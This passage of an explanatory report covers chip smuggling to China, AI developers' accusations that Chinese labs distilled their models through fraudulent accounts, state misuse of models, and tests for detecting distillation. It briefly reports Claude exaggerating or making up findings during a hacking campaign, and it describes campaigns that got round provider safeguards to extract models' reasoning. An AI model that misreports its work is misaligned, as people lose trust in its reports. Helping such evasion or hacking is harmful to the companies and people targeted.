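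The inspection missed the dummies because it relied on counting boxes and reading labels. Switching the machines on would have revealed them immediately.

Prosecutors say the defendants deceived Super Micro's compliance staff. When some of the staff questioned suspicious orders, Liaw pressed them to "speed up their compliance review", according to an Associated Press story carried as Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant. It says that it is cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

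### What prosecutors allege and what Sun admitted

Company-1 spent $2.5 billion on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, and news reports often describe that whole sum as technology diverted to China. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, reached China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. For the rest, they allege that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many machines and that "most" of them went to China. If so, China received more than $1.25 billion worth, but the published charges do not document this shipment by shipment.

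On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters story). Part of the case is now admitted rather than alleged. The plea is better evidence that the scheme existed than of its size, because someone can be guilty of conspiring to smuggle however many servers were shipped. It also doesn't bind the other defendants. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive.

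Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or was going to (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). This denial concerns what Nvidia believed and leaves open what happened to the chips. Under questioning, Huang said that he did think "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but that the problem arose after server makers had bought the chips. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

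Smaller cases follow the same pattern of a front company and a false destination. In Operation Gatekeeper, a man named Hsu, acting for the firm Hao Global, ordered $55.6 million of Nvidia hardware from Lenovo and said the user was an AI company in Thailand. Commerce agents stopped the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, according to The Wire China. In Florida, prosecutors said two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported that two Chinese nationals arrested in August 2025 had allegedly shipped tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips from El Monte, near Los Angeles.

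### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI used cases like these to estimate how much compute had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It measured compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. An A100 equals about a third of a unit, and a B200, the strongest chip named in Epoch's list of cases, equals more than two.

Epoch first listed the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. They covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro allegations account for 141,000 H100-equivalents and those about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for 111,000, together almost nine-tenths of the total. When Epoch published its estimate in April 2026, no court had ruled on the Super Micro charges, and the Megaspeed figure came from journalists.

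Epoch then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumed that such reports are about 80 per cent accurate, with a range of 61 to 94 per cent. It also discounted the big cases individually, assuming that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers had gone to China and allowing for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's had.

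The third step was to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch had no direct evidence for this, and its central assumption, that a quarter of diverted compute has been detected, was influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Epoch argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

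The total depends heavily on this assumption. If the known cases are a quarter of the total, the total is four times as large as the known cases. The last column of the table below also reduces the Super Micro figure by a quarter and the Megaspeed figure by half. These reductions are illustrative, chosen from within or near Epoch's ranges.

| Share of smuggling detected | Alleged cases at face value (282,000) | After the 80% accuracy discount | With Super Micro and Megaspeed also cut |
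|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 350,000 | 280,000 | 190,000 |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | 2.26 million | 1.53 million |

Epoch's median for this half of its work is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. That is less than half of the 1.13 million obtained by dividing 282,000 by a quarter. As the table shows, the discounts explain most of the gap. The rest arises because Epoch ran a simulation instead of dividing one number by another. The simulation draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total and repeats this many times. The median of those totals can differ from the result of combining the medians of the individual quantities.

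The study gives the detection rate as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a note. The medians are almost identical (25 and 24.5 per cent), so the central estimate hardly depends on which range Epoch used, but the low estimate does. With the figures in the last column, detection of 60 per cent instead of 80 raises the total from about 190,000 to 255,000.

Dividing the known amount of smuggling by a detection rate also assumes that undetected smuggling grows in proportion to what has been found. When two schemes make up most of the known total, discovering a third of similar size would raise the estimate sharply, even though the amount actually smuggled had not changed.

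### The estimate from the Chinese market

Epoch checked its figure using evidence about sellers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, and dealers advertise to attract customers. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips and spoke to 11. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

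For 2024, Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widened the range to 20 to 200 dealers. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the H20 was banned and, according to the Financial Times, more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves.

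This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The range is wide because Epoch multiplied an uncertain number of dealers by a very uncertain volume for each. A reporter who sees a dealer's stock can confirm that smuggled chips are on sale, but the annual sales of dealers who never spoke to a reporter are guesswork.

Epoch averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the set built from known cases. The combined median was 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the dealer estimate, despite that estimate's lower weight, because both sets contain a few very high results that raise the median when the sets are averaged. Averaging also narrows the interval, so the combined estimate looks more certain than either estimate alone. The added certainty is justified only to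 the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent, and both estimates rely partly on the same press investigations.

If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Lawful sales were also large, with the H20s imported before the ban worth around 220,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch calls it "almost certain" that more than 300,000 were smuggled, but its own interval implies about a one-in-twenty chance that the total is below 290,000.

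### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two earlier estimates were lower than Epoch's but within its range. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, added a figure for 2025. The table gives the medians as Epoch reports them, in thousands.

| | Chips: CNAS and ChinaTalk | Chips: Epoch | H100-equivalents: CNAS and ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents: Epoch |
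|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136 (CNAS) | 169 | 103 (CNAS) | 159 |
| 2025 | 216 (ChinaTalk) | 280 | 312 (ChinaTalk) | 480 |
| Both years | 378 (ChinaTalk) | 466 | 452 (ChinaTalk) | 663 |

The totals are not exact sums, because adding the medians of uncertain quantities does not usually give the median of their total. Epoch's total is about 25% higher in chips and nearly 50% higher in computing power. Most of the additional gap in computing power comes from the type of chip. Epoch assumed that smugglers were moving more H100s and fewer A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips in 2025 were B200s or their successors. The Super Micro charges and the Financial Times's reporting both support the assumption about 2025.

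The agreement between the three estimates is weaker confirmation than it seems. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 forward. Epoch also took its range for the number of dealers in 2024, and most of its range for their sales, from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much an average dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. Only Epoch's count of known cases is independent, and its result depends mainly on the detection rate.

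### Megaspeed, from missing chips to an indictment

Megaspeed shows how a claim can become stronger while the amount in question remains uncertain. The company, founded in 2023, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. Late that year, American inspectors visited its Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of a New York Times investigation. A cloud company earns nothing from servers in crates, so the finding suggested that Megaspeed might be planning to send them elsewhere, though the building might also not have been ready.

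Tom's Hardware reported that officials had also noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its known data centres seemed able to hold. Bloomberg later reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites had found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Epoch's figure of 50,000 diverted chips is the difference between the two. Those chips were unaccounted for, but they could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that the survey missed. At that stage the evidence supported a claim of exposure and a suspicion of transfer.

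In June 2025, officials and local police checked Megaspeed's Singapore site in person (the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. In November 2026, the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Eight days later, the Departments of Commerce and Justice took the unusual step of commenting on an open investigation to correct what they called inaccurate information (U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026)).

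Huang's position changed as the evidence grew. On 1 December he told House lawmakers in a prepared statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the interview, according to Meeks, he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. Two days later he told the Senate, in the past tense, that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was doing so, and promised to find out what had happened.

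On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment, adding a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, as a defendant. They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged for the servers to be shipped to China and used his own companies to hide who was buying them (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They say Liaw texted him in July 2025: "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, as Oreskovic (2026) noted in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

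Prosecutors have now formally alleged a transfer, which they will have to prove if the case reaches trial. Shao is a fugitive and is believed to be in China. Megaspeed, which is not one of the three defendants, has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation.

The new charges also suggest that Epoch's total may include some machines twice. Epoch counted Super Micro and Megaspeed separately because Megaspeed did not seem to be Company-1 and reportedly bought its hardware from Nvidia and another supplier. Prosecutors now say that Super Micro servers went to China on Megaspeed's behalf. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in those servers, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to 171,000, but the separate suppliers make so large an overlap unlikely.

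### Compute rented abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting servers in a country such as Malaysia. American rules generally permit this if the customer is not on a sanctions list and the work is not for a prohibited purpose, such as certain military uses. The smuggling estimates do not include rented compute.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training a model on about 300 rented servers. They planned to take the finished model home.

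The amount of compute that Chinese firms rent in this way is much harder to estimate than the amount smuggled, because a lawful rental leads to no prosecution and no chips go missing. Nvidia could establish from its survey of Megaspeed that equipment equivalent to 86,000 processors was where it should have been, but not who was logged in to it. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent computing power to customers possibly linked to China's military, Huang replied that "they're not my customers" and that knowing the end user was "a real problem". Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect where its chips are, but Huang acknowledged that not every customer or country will accept it. A chip's location also would not identify the person renting it.

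Two proposals focus on the user instead. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The rule would have covered American providers and their foreign resellers, but not a Singaporean company renting out servers it owned. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would go further by letting Commerce require a licence to use a controlled chip over a network, much as it already does for shipping one.

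### Who uses the chips in China

Prosecutors have little reason to trace a chip to its final user, because under export law the offence is complete once someone knowingly sends it to China without a licence, whether the buyer is a missile laboratory or a video-game studio. Epoch's dealer estimate doesn't identify final users either, because it is based on what sellers offered.

Some known buyers are plainly commercial. One broker in Epoch's list, who called himself William, arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. Private AI companies also obviously need the chips. A shipment to one of them shows exposure to the state, but doesn't show that the state received the chips.

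The December indictment comes closer to linking the chips to the Chinese state. The US attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, said that Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military". The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that the Justice Department also says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. The story adds that the defendants allegedly directed chips to the Chinese military itself, which is more than McDonald said. "Ties" could mean anything from a supply contract to military ownership. And if Shao's companies were fronts for other buyers, as prosecutors allege, one of them making missile parts does not show that the chips were used for missiles.

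Some American officials suspect that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, has links to Chinese intelligence. Oreskovic also cites a New York Times report that several of the company's executives had direct contact with a Chinese spy agency. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. If the report is accurate, the contact is a reason to investigate whether the agency knew of the shipments, but it does not establish that the agency ordered them or received any chips.

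Chinese tender records show military bodies and universities buying restricted Nvidia chips from small local suppliers. These records are more direct evidence that the state received the chips, though they seldom show how the suppliers got them. The clearest admission in a criminal case concerns chip-design tools rather than AI chips. In July 2025, the American company Cadence Design Systems agreed to plead guilty over the transfer of such tools to China's National University of Defense Technology. Fortune reports that American officials believe the university builds supercomputers used to simulate nuclear explosions. Because the university belongs to the armed forces, the plea supports a claim that the Chinese state received the tools. The public charges over smuggled AI chips do not yet support a similar claim about the chips.

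## What AI companies' own logs show about copying and state users

Nvidia can't track its chips after a server maker sells them. A company that offers a model over the internet can keep monitoring its customers because every query passes through its systems. Its logs record what a customer did in far more detail than a shipping document could. The logs are less reliable for identifying the customer, and outsiders almost never see them. The public gets reports in which the company describes its own logs and accuses a rival or a government.

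### What a model provider can see

An account has a name, an email address and usually a payment card, all of which can be false or stolen. Each request comes from a network address, which may point to a city or only to a reseller's server. Request metadata is the technical information that software sends with a prompt, such as the time, the program in use and sometimes a label for the person or project. The prompts themselves often reveal the most, because people paste in code, documents and even passwords, and explain what they are working on.

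Analysts connect accounts by what they share, such as a card, an address or requests sent at the same moment. Resellers make this harder. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, does not sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so people there go through resellers that open accounts in bulk under false identities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude's answers with those of unrelated customers. A provider also sees less when it has agreed not to keep a business customer's prompts.

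### Anthropic's first accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributed each campaign to a particular lab "with high confidence", based on network addresses, metadata, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour.

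| | Exchanges | What the requests sought | Specific basis for naming the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to individual researchers at the lab |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision and, later, Claude's reasoning | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
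| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the lab's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for less than one per cent.

The evidence against DeepSeek is strong about who asked the questions, if Anthropic read its metadata correctly, but weaker about whether the company organised the questioning, since a few employees with a script could produce 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic also found that the accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, which suggests more than individual curiosity. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic reported that nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That suggests a single operator controlled the accounts, but it doesn't do much to show who that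 was, because any keen customer might switch as quickly.

The 24,000 accounts are a poor measure of the labs' effort. Many probably belonged to resellers with other customers, and Anthropic said that Moonshot had used only hundreds of accounts.

### From answers to a trained model

Anthropic's logs directly record the questions, the answers, and when and how often each account asked. The claim that a Chinese lab received the answers depends on attributing the accounts to that lab, and the pattern of requests is the basis for claiming that the lab wanted them for training. Anthropic described tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, spread over hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. Few ordinary customers behave like that, though a company comparing its own product with Claude might also send large, repetitive batches.

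Normally, only the lab's own computers record whether the answers went into a particular model. To measure how much the answers helped, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. Anthropic wrote that the labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", but its post gave no measurement to support this.

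The number of requests is at best a rough guide to how much a developer gained by copying a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of words used to train a large model from scratch, but developers use distilled answers mainly in a later stage of training, which needs much less data. DeepSeek reported in its paper on the reasoning model R1 that it had greatly improved several small models by training them on about 800,000 examples. A set a fifth that size could plausibly help a small model or teach a larger one a narrow skill, but it could not account for the general ability of a leading model.

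A provider can sometimes learn more about a lab's work because the lab's engineers use the provider's model as a programming assistant. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such prompts could show what went into a model, but not how much worse the model would have been without it.

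### The accusations of June and September

In June 2026, Anthropic told American senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, had run a larger campaign. Lawfare reported 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September report accused seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five.

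| | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Main use of Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Collecting written-out reasoning to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answering its own customers, and saving some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | The same |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaning up reasoning it had already collected, and grading outputs |
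| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replaying its users' sessions to produce training data |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic said that SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also said that MiniMax had used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered only American models, and inferred that the reseller's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training.

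These numbers weaken the argument that the volumes were too small to matter. At July's rate, DeepSeek's February total would have taken about four hours to reach. But the later totals include more than copying. When Moonshot forwarded a customer's question to Claude and returned the answer, the exchange counted towards the total whether or not Moonshot saved it. Much of Zhipu's traffic was data cleaning. Alibaba also used Claude to research model design and build its internal systems, which is help with development rather than distillation.

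The two Alibaba totals overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after 5 June. Either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later connected more accounts to it. Sorting traffic by lab is also difficult, because Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

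### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI sent a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's post. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after R1 appeared. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that in the memo OpenAI also linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees and said that other Chinese model makers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for building competitors.

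Google's account differs from the other two on who was responsible for distillation, which it presents as corporate espionage practised in many countries. In February, Google (2026) said it had seen frequent attempts to extract its models' abilities by "private sector entities all over the world", but no direct attacks on leading models by the kind of hacking group that usually works for a state. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, Google's model, to make it reveal its full reasoning. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google's systems recognised it in real time. The focus on China in the other two companies' disclosures may partly reflect which competitors worry them most.

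### The replies and the accuser's interest

None of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. DeepSeek had earlier denied the original charge about R1, saying in reviewer exchanges published with its September 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepted that its base model, like most others, had absorbed AI-written text from the web. Yusuf Mahmood cited DeepSeek's use of "external data" as support for the charge in testimony to Congress in April 2026, but the term could mean ordinary web pages.

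China's commerce ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The ministry was replying to American officials, not Anthropic. A joint government advisory on the subject appeared the same month.

Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" from competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is "widely used and legitimate" when developers apply it to their own models, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Tian's argument is therefore a defense against the charge that copying is inherently wrong, but not against a charge of fraud.

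Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), whose title calls the founders of China's AI labs politically stupid, shows little sympathy for the accused but makes a sharper criticism of Anthropic. It argues that Anthropic used the label "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract by training on a model's answers, opening accounts by fraud, and forwarding customers' data without telling them. The essay says Anthropic's aim was to persuade Congress to outlaw training on another model's outputs. It adds that evidence given to Congress can damage a company's value without ever being tested in court.

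Anthropic has an interest in these findings. It competes with the accused firms, some of which give models away, and its February post used the findings to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. Distillation lets a lab build a model with fewer chips, which might seem to weaken the case for controls, but Anthropic replied that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips. Its logs don't record what hardware a lab owns, so they provide no evidence for or against that claim.

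Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its conclusions about national security than to doubt its counts. If it had invented millions of requests, it would risk exposure by the cloud providers, other AI labs and authorities with whom it says it shared technical details. In its September report, Anthropic also admits things that reflect badly on it, including that some attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded. But it could count requests honestly and still interpret ambiguous traffic in the way that suits it.

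Outsiders could check very little. Anthropic said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but the February post contained totals, descriptions and one sample prompt that approximated the real ones. Readers can look up when MiniMax released a model, but they can't compare the metadata with a researcher's public profile, because Anthropic published neither. It also did not name the partners that had seen the same activity or MiniMax's alleged shell company, so journalists can't look up the company's owners. Researchers can run statistical tests on the finished models, but that is a separate kind of evidence.

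If the attributions are right, the logs prove transfer, since Claude's answers reached Chinese companies. The February post's statement that foreign labs "can then feed" the copied abilities into military and intelligence systems is a claim of exposure, and the post reports no case of this happening.

### State users who thought they were using a Chinese model

The September report describes customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek who apparently worked for governments and whose questions the two companies forwarded to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance material about a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police, and from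 an IT operator handling data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry.

If Anthropic is right about these users, state bodies or their contractors used an American model while believing it was Chinese. The state received American AI capabilities only in the limited sense of using the service. This also counts against the idea that Beijing arranged the forwarding, because a government would have good reason not to want its police and military data sent to a company in San Francisco.

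The identification of the PLA user is less certain than that of the police engineers. It appears to depend mostly on what the footage showed, and city police could plausibly have recordings from the same cameras.

### Attributing an account to a government

When a state uses a model itself, the dispute is almost entirely about attribution. In its best-known case, Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it had disrupted a hacking campaign by a group it judged, with high confidence, to be Chinese state-sponsored. The group had used Claude's programming agent against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated or made up its findings.

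Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are the network addresses, domain names and file fingerprints that let other defenders search for the same intruders and compare them with known groups. The report also did not give the evidence that connected the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could examine the details, but the public could not.

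The September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint for newer cases. It publishes indicators for several hacking groups, including one it connects to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That group targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, partly through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had published its own account of the same Wi-Fi method in July. Outside investigators can work with this evidence. The report mentions the 2025 campaign only in passing and uses the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored".

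Prompts can contain identifying details that don't appear in the traces left on a victim's network. People in three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location from Anthropic but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs to Claude, and their documents carried official branding. Anthropic then used public sources to confirm some of their roles. In a case involving the Central African Republic, a tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operator, and the group independently confirmed who was involved.

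Users also lie or boast about their connections. A developer of anti-torpedo software posed as an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the developer was connected with a Chinese one. A Russian team building attack drones said it had defence ministry funding, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers.

The wording of an attribution therefore matters. Anthropic had low confidence that the person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer. It had medium confidence that a contractor working for government clients ran another operation, which wrote briefings on dissidents. It claimed high confidence that an influence campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. A headline calling these operations "state-backed" hides these differences.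 When a contractor is involved, it is also unclear how much the client knew about the tools.

One group in the report shows the risk of inferring hackers' employer from their location. Its Chinese-speaking members apparently worked from Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They scanned foreign government networks and collected foreign military documents, which would suit an intelligence agency. But Anthropic also says their hands-on break-ins concentrated on victims inside China, which would be unusual for a Chinese spy service. Much of the same evidence would fit students building a portfolio, and one member was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no sponsor.

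The sophistication of an attack used to help show who was behind it, because only well-funded teams could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal", because a lone activist with an AI agent can do work that once took a team.

The clearest case of a state receiving AI capabilities comes from Mali, where a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the national intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended Claude's help, but the platform stayed in place because it was already running on the service's own machines with a locally installed model.

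Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 scientific research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### OpenAI's and Google's reports on state users

OpenAI has published similar reports since February 2024, when it and Microsoft closed accounts they linked to hacking groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In October 2025 it said it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. Some of the users wanted help drafting proposals for social media monitoring tools. The companies also exchange leads. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya whose operators were posing as ordinary citizens, though Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved.

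Google's threat researchers investigate break-ins as well as its own model's logs, so they can compare a suspect's prompts with traces on a victim's network. This makes attribution sounder than either source would alone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of other companies' AI tools as well as Gemini. According to Mancini's *Google* (2026), the November report found that attackers now use AI agents to study software updates, work out which flaw each one repaired and build an attack on it without human involvement. This is evidence of what attackers can do, but it does not identify a government behind any particular attack.

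Google's September findings show that hackers linked to China have begun installing AI models on the cloud networks they break into, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). Developers' logs don't record this use, because a model running on a victim's machines sends no requests to its developer.

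## Testing a model for signs that it was trained on another

Outsiders can't read Anthropic's logs, but they can question a finished model and, if its weights are open, download and examine them. Researchers use this access to look for traces of distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on answers from another (the teacher).

### Names and writing habits

The simplest test is to ask a model who made it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes answers that it is Claude when asked in English. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese, according to *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of the 41 models tested named the wrong developer, including models from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the French company Mistral.

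A model's use of the wrong name for itself can have an innocent cause, because the public web contains a lot of AI-written text and writing about chatbots. ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times in the training text of OLMo 3, an open American model. Before OLMo 3 had any training as an assistant, about a quarter of its replies identified it as a GPT model. After it was trained on 1,000 answers written by people, the share rose to 45.5 per cent.

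Real distillation can also change the name a model gives itself. When the same experimenters instead used 1,000 answers from Claude Sonnet 4, with every mention of AI companies removed, the model claimed to be Claude in 52.8 per cent of replies, compared with 2.8 per cent after the human-written answers. Style seems to be the main reason, because rewriting the answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested with them. A developer can also train a model to give the right name, so a model that names itself correctly may still have been distilled from another.

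A model's style is easy to recognise. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a classifier that identifies with high accuracy which of several models wrote a text, and does better than chance from the first few words. But two models can write alike without either having learned from the other, because many developers train on the same public collections of questions and answers. Some of these collections were written by a stronger model, and a lab that trains a model on one passes on the stronger model's habits without opening an account with its maker.

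*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that similarity between models' outputs can mislead. It compares two open research models trained separately on nearly the same text. Their outputs had a similarity score of 0.80, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and a model built directly from it. An earlier test based on similarity would have wrongly linked the two separately trained models.

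### Tests for copied weights

Training starts from random numbers, so the weights of two separately trained models don't line up, even if the training data were identical. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether two models had separate random starting points. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs drawn from 21 open-weight models. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2. The test would be useful if someone stole a model's weights and then altered them. But it treats a distilled student as independent, because the student has its own starting point.

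Kuditipudi and colleagues can test a model without seeing its weights. Developers usually shuffle their training data, and often only they know the order. A model tends to remember text slightly better if it came late in training, so the original model's owner checks whether the suspect model assigns higher probability to passages from late in the owner's order. An unrelated model could match a random order only by chance. The researchers estimated that the queries for one test would cost about $180 at a small commercial model's rates. The suspects in their main experiments were built from the owner's weights, so the error rates measured there don't carry over to models that learned only from the original model's answers.

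### A test for copied answers

In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues looked for distillation itself. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of distillation.

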